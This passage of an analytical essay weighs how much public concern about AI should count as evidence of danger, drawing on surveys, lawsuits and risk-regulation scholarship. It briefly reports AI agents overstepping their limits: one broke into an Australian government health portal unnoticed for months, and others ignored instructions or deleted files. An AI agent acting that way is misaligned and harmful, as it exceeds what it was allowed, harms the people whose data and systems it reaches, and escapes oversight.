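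The experiments are good evidence that worrying about one danger does not automatically make people worry less about another. But they measured reactions to five headlines only a few minutes after people read them. They also could not test critics' concerns about how politicians spend their time and how governments spend research money. All three experiments took place in the first half of 2024, when extinction was less prominent in the news than in September 2026.

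In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested advocacy messages on 1,063 people and report that concern rises when campaigners talk about lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental health. They argue that people tend to avoid thinking about death and find it hard to connect extinction with their own lives. The study concerns what mobilises people, so it doesn't show which danger is greater.

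### Failures that people notice and miss

People's worries also depend on which failures they can see. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, surveyed 960 Americans about generative AI. They wrote 24 scenarios about a fictional chatbot, many based on real incidents, to illustrate 12 kinds of failure. In one, a person cooking for a friend with a nut allergy asks the chatbot for recipes and gets one that contains nuts.

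Half of the versions described only what the user was trying to do, and participants had to suggest what might go wrong. They mostly named faults in the chatbot's output. Poor or unsatisfactory answers came up in 27.8% of the responses and invented facts in 26.7%. Participants rarely mentioned malicious use or how companies collect and use data, although both are common in published reports of incidents.

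Li and colleagues attribute this to experience. Most participants (93%) used generative AI, and users see wrong answers for themselves but can't see whose writing or personal details went into the system. People who didn't use AI were more likely to raise concerns about data, and some gave these as a reason for avoiding the technology.

The Carnegie Mellon study's method may exaggerate the gap. Most scenarios asked participants to imagine themselves as the user, and few people imagine using AI to commit a crime. Participants may know about malicious use but not think of it when imagining an everyday task such as planning dinner. In the Quinnipiac poll, where the question mentioned misuse explicitly, more people chose misuse than autonomous agents.

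When participants saw a complete scenario, they nearly always thought the failure was likely in real life. They judged physical harm less likely than other harms, and it was also the least common kind in the published incidents. This is weak evidence that people can rank AI's present harms sensibly.

The harms that survey participants named also depended on the prompt. When asked about AI's effects in general, they mostly mentioned broad social problems, including lost jobs (12.8% of responses), environmental damage (11.6%) and weaker creativity or critical thinking (10.4%). When given a scenario, they also mentioned injuries, legal trouble and trouble at school or work.

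### The record so far

Job loss is the concern with the clearest numbers. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 71% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. *Fortune* reported that Goldman Sachs has counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026.

That is about 5,000 a month. American employers lay off or dismiss roughly 1.7 million people in a typical month, so if all of these layoffs were American, they would make up about 0.3% of the total. The true effect could be smaller, since companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or larger, since the count misses companies that stop hiring because of AI. The count is far too small to confirm the public's expectation, but three years of data can't refute an expectation about the next 20.

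AI companies have been sued over alleged harm to young people. In October 2026 eight American states sued OpenAI, following a suit by Florida in June, according to the news site Tech Policy Press. The states allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and in some cases failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI, which also faces more than a dozen private suits, says it has built strong protections for young users. Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, had faced suits over the deaths of minors before it announced its bankruptcy, also in October, *Futurism* reported.

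Counting lawsuits leaves out families who never sued and includes claims that a court may reject. It also can't show whether suicide is more common among young people who use chatbots than among those who don't. Answering that would require comparing the two groups, as researchers did to settle whether the MMR vaccine causes autism.

Most of the public record on influence campaigns comes from the companies whose products the campaigns use. In October 2026 OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind a Russian and an Iranian operation. The news site The Record reports that the Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. Some of the Russian operators' claims spread widely enough that officials denied them. These figures measure what the operators published, and nobody has counted the people they persuaded. They would also omit any campaign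 that OpenAI failed to detect or that used another company's model.

OpenAI has also published cases in which its own agents misbehaved, 19 of them by mid-October 2026, according to *Fortune*. In one, an agent broke into an Australian government portal for health insurance data, and the government did not learn of it for about three months. These cases confirm that agents can do things nobody wanted, but estimating how often they do would require knowing how many tasks the agents carried out and what share of the failures OpenAI noticed and published.

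The Pew and Quinnipiac surveys cover other concerns as well, and several of them have no count at all:

| Concern | Share of Americans | What somebody has counted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 71% expect it | Layoffs that companies attribute to AI |
| Inaccurate information from AI | 66% highly concerned | Some kinds of error, such as invented citations in court filings |
| AI agents harming humanity | 33% worry more about this than about misuse | 19 cases at one company |
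| People using AI to harm humanity | 52% worry more about this than about agents | Campaigns that companies detected |
| Biased decisions | 55% highly concerned | Individual cases, with no total |
| Personal information becoming less secure | 71% expect it | No total for breaches due to AI |
| Less connection between people | 57% highly concerned | Nothing comparable |
| A threat to human survival | 73% concerned | Nothing |

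A harm may go uncounted because it is rare or because it is hard to attribute. Loneliness has many causes, and people whose data leaked seldom learn whether AI played a part. The harm from lead in petrol was similarly hard to attribute.

The absence of a catastrophe so far is almost no evidence either way about the risk to human survival. At the safety researcher's yearly risk of 1.05%, the chance of getting through the four years after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 would be about 96%. At the superforecasters' rate, it would be 99.98%. Four safe years are therefore only about 1.04 times as likely at the superforecasters' rate as at the researcher's.

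## How much weight public concern about AI should carry

Just over half of American adults are more concerned than excited about AI. A government could treat that figure as evidence that AI is dangerous, and also as a statement of what people want, like a vote. For example, someone may object to AI judges because she thinks they would convict more innocent people, and a test of the system could show whether she is right. If she objects because she thinks only a human being should send another to prison, a lower error rate won't address her objection.

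In the 2000s, American lawyers and psychologists debated whether the law should respect public fears about risk. They used nuclear power, guns and pesticides as examples, and some of their arguments apply to AI better than others.

### Sunstein's case for following the statistics

In *The Laws of Fear* (2001), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein reviewed Slovic's collected papers. Slovic's experiments showed that people misjudge causes of death, often because some deaths are easier to remember. Elected officials respond to alarm, so public money goes to the hazards that frighten people. Sunstein concluded, as Slovic had not, that the law should usually follow the evidence, because what matters most of the time is "actual risk, not perceived risk".

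He also described an error he called probability neglect, in which people who feel strongly about a bad outcome think about the outcome and hardly at all about its probability. They would pay about as much to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of a dreaded death as to remove a 1 in 1,000 risk. He proposed giving decisions about risk to expert agencies that weigh costs against benefits and that politicians can't easily overrule.

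Sunstein says that judging by memorable examples is often sensible for someone without time or data, and he accepts that science leaves gaps. His argument is hard to apply to AI because the gaps are so large. Experts at the Environmental Protection Agency could rank radon above toxic waste because they had estimates of the harm from each. Nobody has such figures for most of the harms that people fear from AI, and published estimates of the yearly risk of extinction differ by a factor of more than 200.

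The polls don't show probability neglect either, since none of them asked for a probability. Sunstein suggested that when the public fears a very unlikely harm, the government might do best to change the subject, because even reassurance keeps people thinking about it. That advice is reasonable only if officials know the harm is very unlikely.

### Slovic's richer concept of risk

Slovic, in *The Psychology of risk*, argues that there is no "actual risk" for the law to follow. Dangers are real, but people invented the concept of risk to cope with them, and every measure of it depends on somebody's choices. Simply counting deaths is a value judgment, because it gives the same weight to the death of someone who chose a hazard and benefited from it as to the death of someone who had no choice and no benefit. Weighting those deaths differently is also a value judgment. Slovic asks, for example,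 whether a risk imposed on a child is more serious than a known risk that an adult accepts.

The choice of how to measure risk does seem to be a matter of opinion, but once people agree to count deaths, it is a fact that smoking kills more Americans than private flying. Sunstein objects on these grounds to Slovic's claim that lay people have a "rival rationality." Some of what looks like a different concept of risk is a mistake about the numbers.

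A list in the National Academies' *Understanding Hazards and Risks*, part of a 1989 report on risk communication, makes it possible to try Slovic's view on AI. It sets out the features of a hazard that raise public concern. AI has many of them:

| Feature that raises concern | How it applies to AI |
| --- | --- |
| People don't understand the process | Even developers often can't explain why a model gave a particular answer |
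| Exposure is involuntary | People can avoid a chatbot, but not an employer's decision to use one |
| Children are at risk | Many young people talk to chatbots for company |
| People distrust those in charge | Most academic AI experts have little confidence in AI companies |
| Risks and benefits fall on different people | Those who lose work may not share in the profits |
| The effects are irreversible | True of extinction, not of a bad recipe |
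| The media pay a lot of attention | They do |

The list explains why AI worries people, but it doesn't show that each feature is a good reason to worry. A regulator could justify stricter rules for a product on the grounds that it endangers children or that the people exposed never agreed to it. She could hardly justify them by pointing to heavy newspaper coverage, yet media attention is on the same list as consent and fairness. Respecting the public's concept of risk therefore has to mean respecting the parts that people would still defend after thinking them over.

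### Kahan and the politics of fear

The Yale law professor Dan Kahan, in *Two Conceptions of Emotion in Risk Regulation*, argues that people use emotion to work out which view of a hazard fits their values. In his example, people react differently to news of the same school shooting. Those with egalitarian values see the dead children and become more afraid of guns, while those with individualist values see teachers whom the law had forbidden to carry guns and become more afraid of gun control.

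Kahan's view is a problem for Sunstein because most of the famous disputes divide the public. Kahan and his colleagues argued that ordinary people's poor reasoning does not easily explain why they split along cultural lines. *Fear of Democracy* (Kahan, Slovic and colleagues, 2006) added that expert cost-benefit analysis hides the fact that a decision about risk often endorses one group's picture of a good society. Experts know more about death rates, but in Kahan's view they have no special insight into which values the law should express.

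In *Misfearing*, Sunstein (2006) answered that people follow their group because they lack the time and knowledge to check for themselves, so cultural loyalty is one more kind of limited reasoning. He wrote that officials should respect people's values, but that "it is hardly undemocratic for them to ignore people's errors of fact". In *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, Kahan and Slovic (2006) replied that a real commitment to democracy forbids dismissing popular views of risk in this way.

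Kahan then spent ten years testing Sunstein's answer. If group loyalty were a shortcut for people who don't think hard, careful thinkers from different groups should disagree less. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2016), his summary of the research, instead reports that the people who scored highest on tests of deliberate reasoning disagreed most along cultural lines about climate change, fracking and carrying concealed handguns. They apparently used their ability to defend their group's position.

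The findings also weaken Slovic's position, although he was one of Kahan's co-authors. If people adopt the factual beliefs that suit their side, there is no single lay concept of risk for the law to respect, and a high rating reflects the rater's allegiances more than the hazard.

Kahan's nanotechnology experiment is the closest to the situation of AI a few years ago, because about 80% of participants had heard little or nothing about the technology. Nearly 90% still had an opinion on whether its risks outweighed its benefits. Feelings explained more of the differences in opinion among people who already knew something about nanotechnology than among those who didn't. They also explained more among people the researchers had informed first. Kahan takes this to mean that people need some information before they can tell what a technology means for their side. He admits that one study can't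 settle the matter. The pattern could also arise because people who know nothing about a subject give nearly random answers, which weakens every correlation, including the one between feeling and opinion.

American liberals have since become much more worried than conservatives that AI might end humanity, roughly as Kahan would predict. This split doesn't show which side is wrong.

Pollsters could find out how much of the public concern about AI is about facts by adapting a question that Kahan's group asked about guns. Among people who opposed more gun control, 87% said it would be wrong to stop law-abiding citizens from owning guns for self-protection even if doing so greatly reduced crime. Pollsters could ask whether people would still object to an AI doctor or manager that had proved safer and fairer than a human one. Those who said yes would be stating a value, so safety tests would be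 unlikely to change their minds.

### Joining analysis to public deliberation

In 1996 a committee of the US National Research Council proposed a way to avoid choosing between experts and the public. Agencies usually let scientists finish their analysis and then summarised it for everyone else. *The Idea of Risk Characterization*, the first chapter of the committee's report, argues that the people affected should help decide at the start what the scientists study, because besides "getting the science right", an agency has to get "the right science".

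The committee's example was dioxin, a toxic by-product of burning waste. The Environmental Protection Agency spent $6 million reassessing its health risks, drawing on research that had cost about $1 billion, and mainly asked how strongly dioxin causes cancer. But many of the decisions that depended on the answer were about where to put incinerators. Dioxin was only one of the chemicals involved, and the neighbours also wanted to know why a district with several toxic sites should get another.

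Another of its cases, a hazardous waste incinerator at East Liverpool, Ohio, is closer to AI. The authorities put off the final risk analysis until after test burns in the finished plant. Some neighbours came to distrust the whole assessment because they feared that by then the owners would have spent so much that the government could not refuse permission, whatever the tests found. AI companies similarly spend heavily on computing and build products on each model before anyone can study its effects on society. People told to wait for evidence about AI can reasonably ask whether anyone will still be able to act on it.

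The evidence for the committee's method is thin. The National Academies' *Understanding Risk* acknowledges that many of its examples had not been carefully evaluated and that there was no clear definition of success. The committee also thought most decisions didn't need the full method. Airline safety had improved for decades while hardly any passengers understood the engineering, because people trusted those in charge.

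The method also assumes that an agency can convene the public and then refuse a permit. But private companies in several countries make many of the important decisions about AI, and no one can act on the public's conclusions unless a government first takes the power to do so. The committee's division of work is still useful without a formal process. The public is well placed to say which harms matter and what it would accept, and then someone has to measure those harms.

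### What alarm adds to an estimate

How much public alarm should raise an estimate of danger depends on the alarm's likelihood ratio, which is how many times as likely the alarm is for a serious hazard as for a harmless one. Suppose a technology is given a 10% chance of being seriously harmful before the public reacts. Alarm with a ratio of 2 raises that estimate to about 18%, while alarm with a ratio of 1.2 raises it to about 12%.

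| Chance of serious harm before the alarm | After an alarm, ratio 1.2 | After an alarm, ratio 2 | After an alarm, ratio 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1.2% | 2.0% | 3.9% |
| 10% | 12% | 18% | 31% |
| 50% | 55% | 67% | 80% |

Nobody knows which column applies to AI. In Mazur's collection, citizens' warnings were true less often than warnings from research institutions, which suggests a low ratio for alarm that starts with lay people. A ratio between 1 and 2 seems a fair guess.

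Even if public alarm doubles the estimated odds of a harm, it matters only for decisions that are already close. Suppose a safety rule costs 15 units and would prevent a harm that costs 100. The rule is worth having if the chance of the harm is above 15%, so an alarm that raises the estimate from 10% to 18% justifies it and one that raises it to 12% doesn't. If the rule costs 5, a government should adopt it before anyone is alarmed. If it costs 50, neither alarm is enough to justify it.

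Anyone who treats public alarm as evidence of danger must also treat its absence as evidence of safety. If 60% of serious hazards and 30% of harmless ones alarm people, alarm doubles the odds that a hazard is serious. Calm multiplies those odds by about 0.57 (40% divided by 70%), which lowers a 10% probability of serious danger to about 6%. By this reasoning, public calm about radon is evidence that radon is safe, which few campaigners who cite polls about AI would accept.

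### Opinions that share a source

A poll of thousands of people would provide thousands of pieces of evidence if each person had judged separately. If twenty people did so and all were alarmed, with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 each, their ratios would multiply to about 38 and raise a 10% chance that the danger is real to 81%. If all twenty had read the same article and knew nothing else, their alarm would be no stronger evidence than the article itself, and a ratio of 1.2 for the article would raise the chance only to 12%.

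Real opinions lie between these extremes. If the errors of any two people have a correlation of r, then the average of n people's opinions is only as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. For 1,000 people and a correlation of 0.2, this is about 5. For a million people it is still about 5, because the number can never exceed 1/r. A bigger poll measures public opinion more precisely, but it hardly improves public opinion as a measure of the hazard.

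News coverage can make the correlation very high. In 1982 somebody in the Chicago area killed seven people by putting cyanide in capsules of the painkiller Tylenol. Slovic reports that the poisonings led to more than 125,000 stories in print alone, all about the same crime.

The polls on AI and human survival came after warnings from people in the industry, so they provide very little additional evidence to someone who has already taken those warnings into account. The rise in concern among adults under 30, who use AI heavily, is more interesting because some of it may come from their own experience. But they also read much the same things online, and the surveys can't separate the two sources.

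### Who is in a position to know

Experts judge well when they do a familiar task and soon learn whether they were right. AI developers can do this when judging whether a model will write working code or answer a medical question correctly, since they can test it the same day. They have no such feedback on how chatbots will affect children or the economy over ten years, and companies will have replaced today's models long before those effects are known.

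Developers, like toxicologists who work for industry, have a stake in whether their product is judged safe, so their reassurances should be discounted. Their warnings should be discounted less, because they go against the company's interest in selling the product, although calling a product dangerously powerful may also impress investors.

Lay people have the advantage of numbers. Hundreds of millions of people use AI for ordinary tasks and see many of its mistakes. They can notice that something is wrong well before an official does, as residents of Flint did with their water. But they can't see effects they have nothing to compare with, such as those on people who don't use AI, and they have no experience of the worst outcomes. The weight their concern deserves therefore depends on which harm they are worried about.

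### Job loss

An illustrator whose commissions have stopped knows of a change that national statistics may not show for years. But she can't see whether new work has appeared elsewhere, or whether her clients would have cut their budgets anyway. First-hand reports are therefore good evidence that AI is changing particular occupations, but poor evidence about whether there will be fewer jobs overall in twenty years, as 71% of Americans expect. Economists have the relevant training and a long record of earlier technologies, but that record includes no machine that can do most kinds of office work.

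Pollsters could get better evidence by asking people what they have seen rather than what they expect. If AI had put 1% of workers out of a job, and each person knew whether 50 other workers had lost theirs, then 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40% of people, would know at least one worker displaced by AI. If only 5% did, the true loss would probably be much smaller. This calculation is rough because job losses cluster in certain trades and towns. People seem to judge how common causes of death are in a similar way, by counting cases among those they know, and that method worked fairly well.

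Public concern about AI may reflect sound values even if the forecast behind it is wrong. Suppose AI raises most people's combined incomes by $300 billion a year, while a million workers lose $50,000 a year each. A cost-benefit analysis would subtract the workers' $50 billion in losses and show a net gain of $250 billion. Fischhoff complains that analysts seldom remind readers that such totals ignore who gains and who loses. Sunstein could answer that the government can tax the winners and compensate the losers, but the workers have good reason to ask for that compensation before they accept the analysis.

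### Harm to children

Parents who blame a chatbot for a child's suicide are in some ways like the parents who blamed the MMR vaccine for their child's autism. Roughly 1 in 10,000 Americans aged 10 to 24 dies by suicide each year. If 5 million of them talked to chatbots regularly, about 500 of those users would die by suicide each year even if chatbots had no effect. A list of such deaths therefore can't show that chatbots raise the rate.

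The parents have a record of the conversations, a kind of evidence the MMR parents lacked. If a chatbot encouraged a child who talked of suicide, they can see this in the log, and the company can correct the fault without knowing how many deaths it caused. Public concern about children should therefore carry a lot of weight as evidence of how particular products behave, but little as evidence of how common the harm is. Researchers could measure that within a few years.

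Slovic's question about whether a risk is imposed or accepted is easy to answer for children, because they can't give informed consent. Even a strict follower of Sunstein could support limits on chatbots for under-18s while the studies continue, provided the limits have small downsides and someone measures them. The downsides may be real, since some lonely children may be better off with a chatbot to talk to.

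### Loss of control

Nobody outside the AI labs has much first-hand evidence about whether people could lose control of advanced AI. Users do see agents ignore instructions or delete the wrong files, and these small failures are some indication of the risk, as the Three Mile Island accident was for nuclear power. But the public's fear of extinction seems to come mostly from experts' warnings and from fiction. People would probably be about as afraid if the experts were mistaken, so their fear adds almost no evidence beyond what the experts have said.

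People who fear AI are not necessarily neglecting probability, since people who multiply carefully can end up just as worried. In 2022, superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%. For 8 billion people, that comes to about 30 million expected deaths, or some 390,000 a year. The AI specialists' estimate of 3% comes to about 3.1 million a year, not far below the 4.2 million deaths that the World Health Organization attributes to outdoor air pollution. Neither figure includes the generations who would never be born. The dispute is therefore over the probability, and no one's estimate of it has a track record.

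AI researchers have no special standing to decide what level of risk is acceptable. A specialist may be the best available source for an estimate that the risk is 3%, but her training doesn't qualify her to judge whether better medicines justify that risk, or whether a few companies may expose everybody to it without asking. On consent and the avoidance of catastrophe, public concern should carry about as much weight as it does on any other question of how people want to live together.

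### Objections from both sides

People who think the public already has too much influence can point to the harm done by acting on fear. Germany's closure of its reactors seems to have caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year. If AI will speed up medical research, a pause would also cause deaths, and nobody could identify the people who died because a drug came late. Giving weight to public alarm also rewards whoever is best at frightening people.

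The National Academies has remarked that organisations never choose between risks, only between options. Even perfect evidence that AI is dangerous would not show that a given rule makes it safer. Suppose a one-year pause delays treatments that would save 100,000 lives. If the pause cuts the chance of extinction by 0.01 percentage points, it saves 800,000 expected lives in a population of 8 billion, so it is worth it. If the work moves to another country instead, the pause saves none. Public concern is almost no evidence of which would happen.

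This seems to me the best reason for caution, and it applies much more to choosing a remedy than to deciding to look for one. The remedies most Americans favour are also fairly modest. Independent safety standards, for example, are easier to revise than a ban.

Those who think officials discount the public too much would say that the accuracy of the public's judgments doesn't matter. The people of East Liverpool had to live beside the incinerator whether or not they understood its chemistry. If nobody has the data to settle how dangerous AI is, leaving the question to experts in practice means leaving it to AI companies, which employ many of them.

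A sceptic can reply that consent gives people a say in the decision without making their estimate of the danger more accurate. The sceptic can add that public opinion is hard to interpret, because answers change with the wording of the question and people who tell pollsters that AI may destroy humanity still use it every day. The point about daily use is weaker than it looks, because people can use a technology and still want limits on it, just as most drivers want speed limits.
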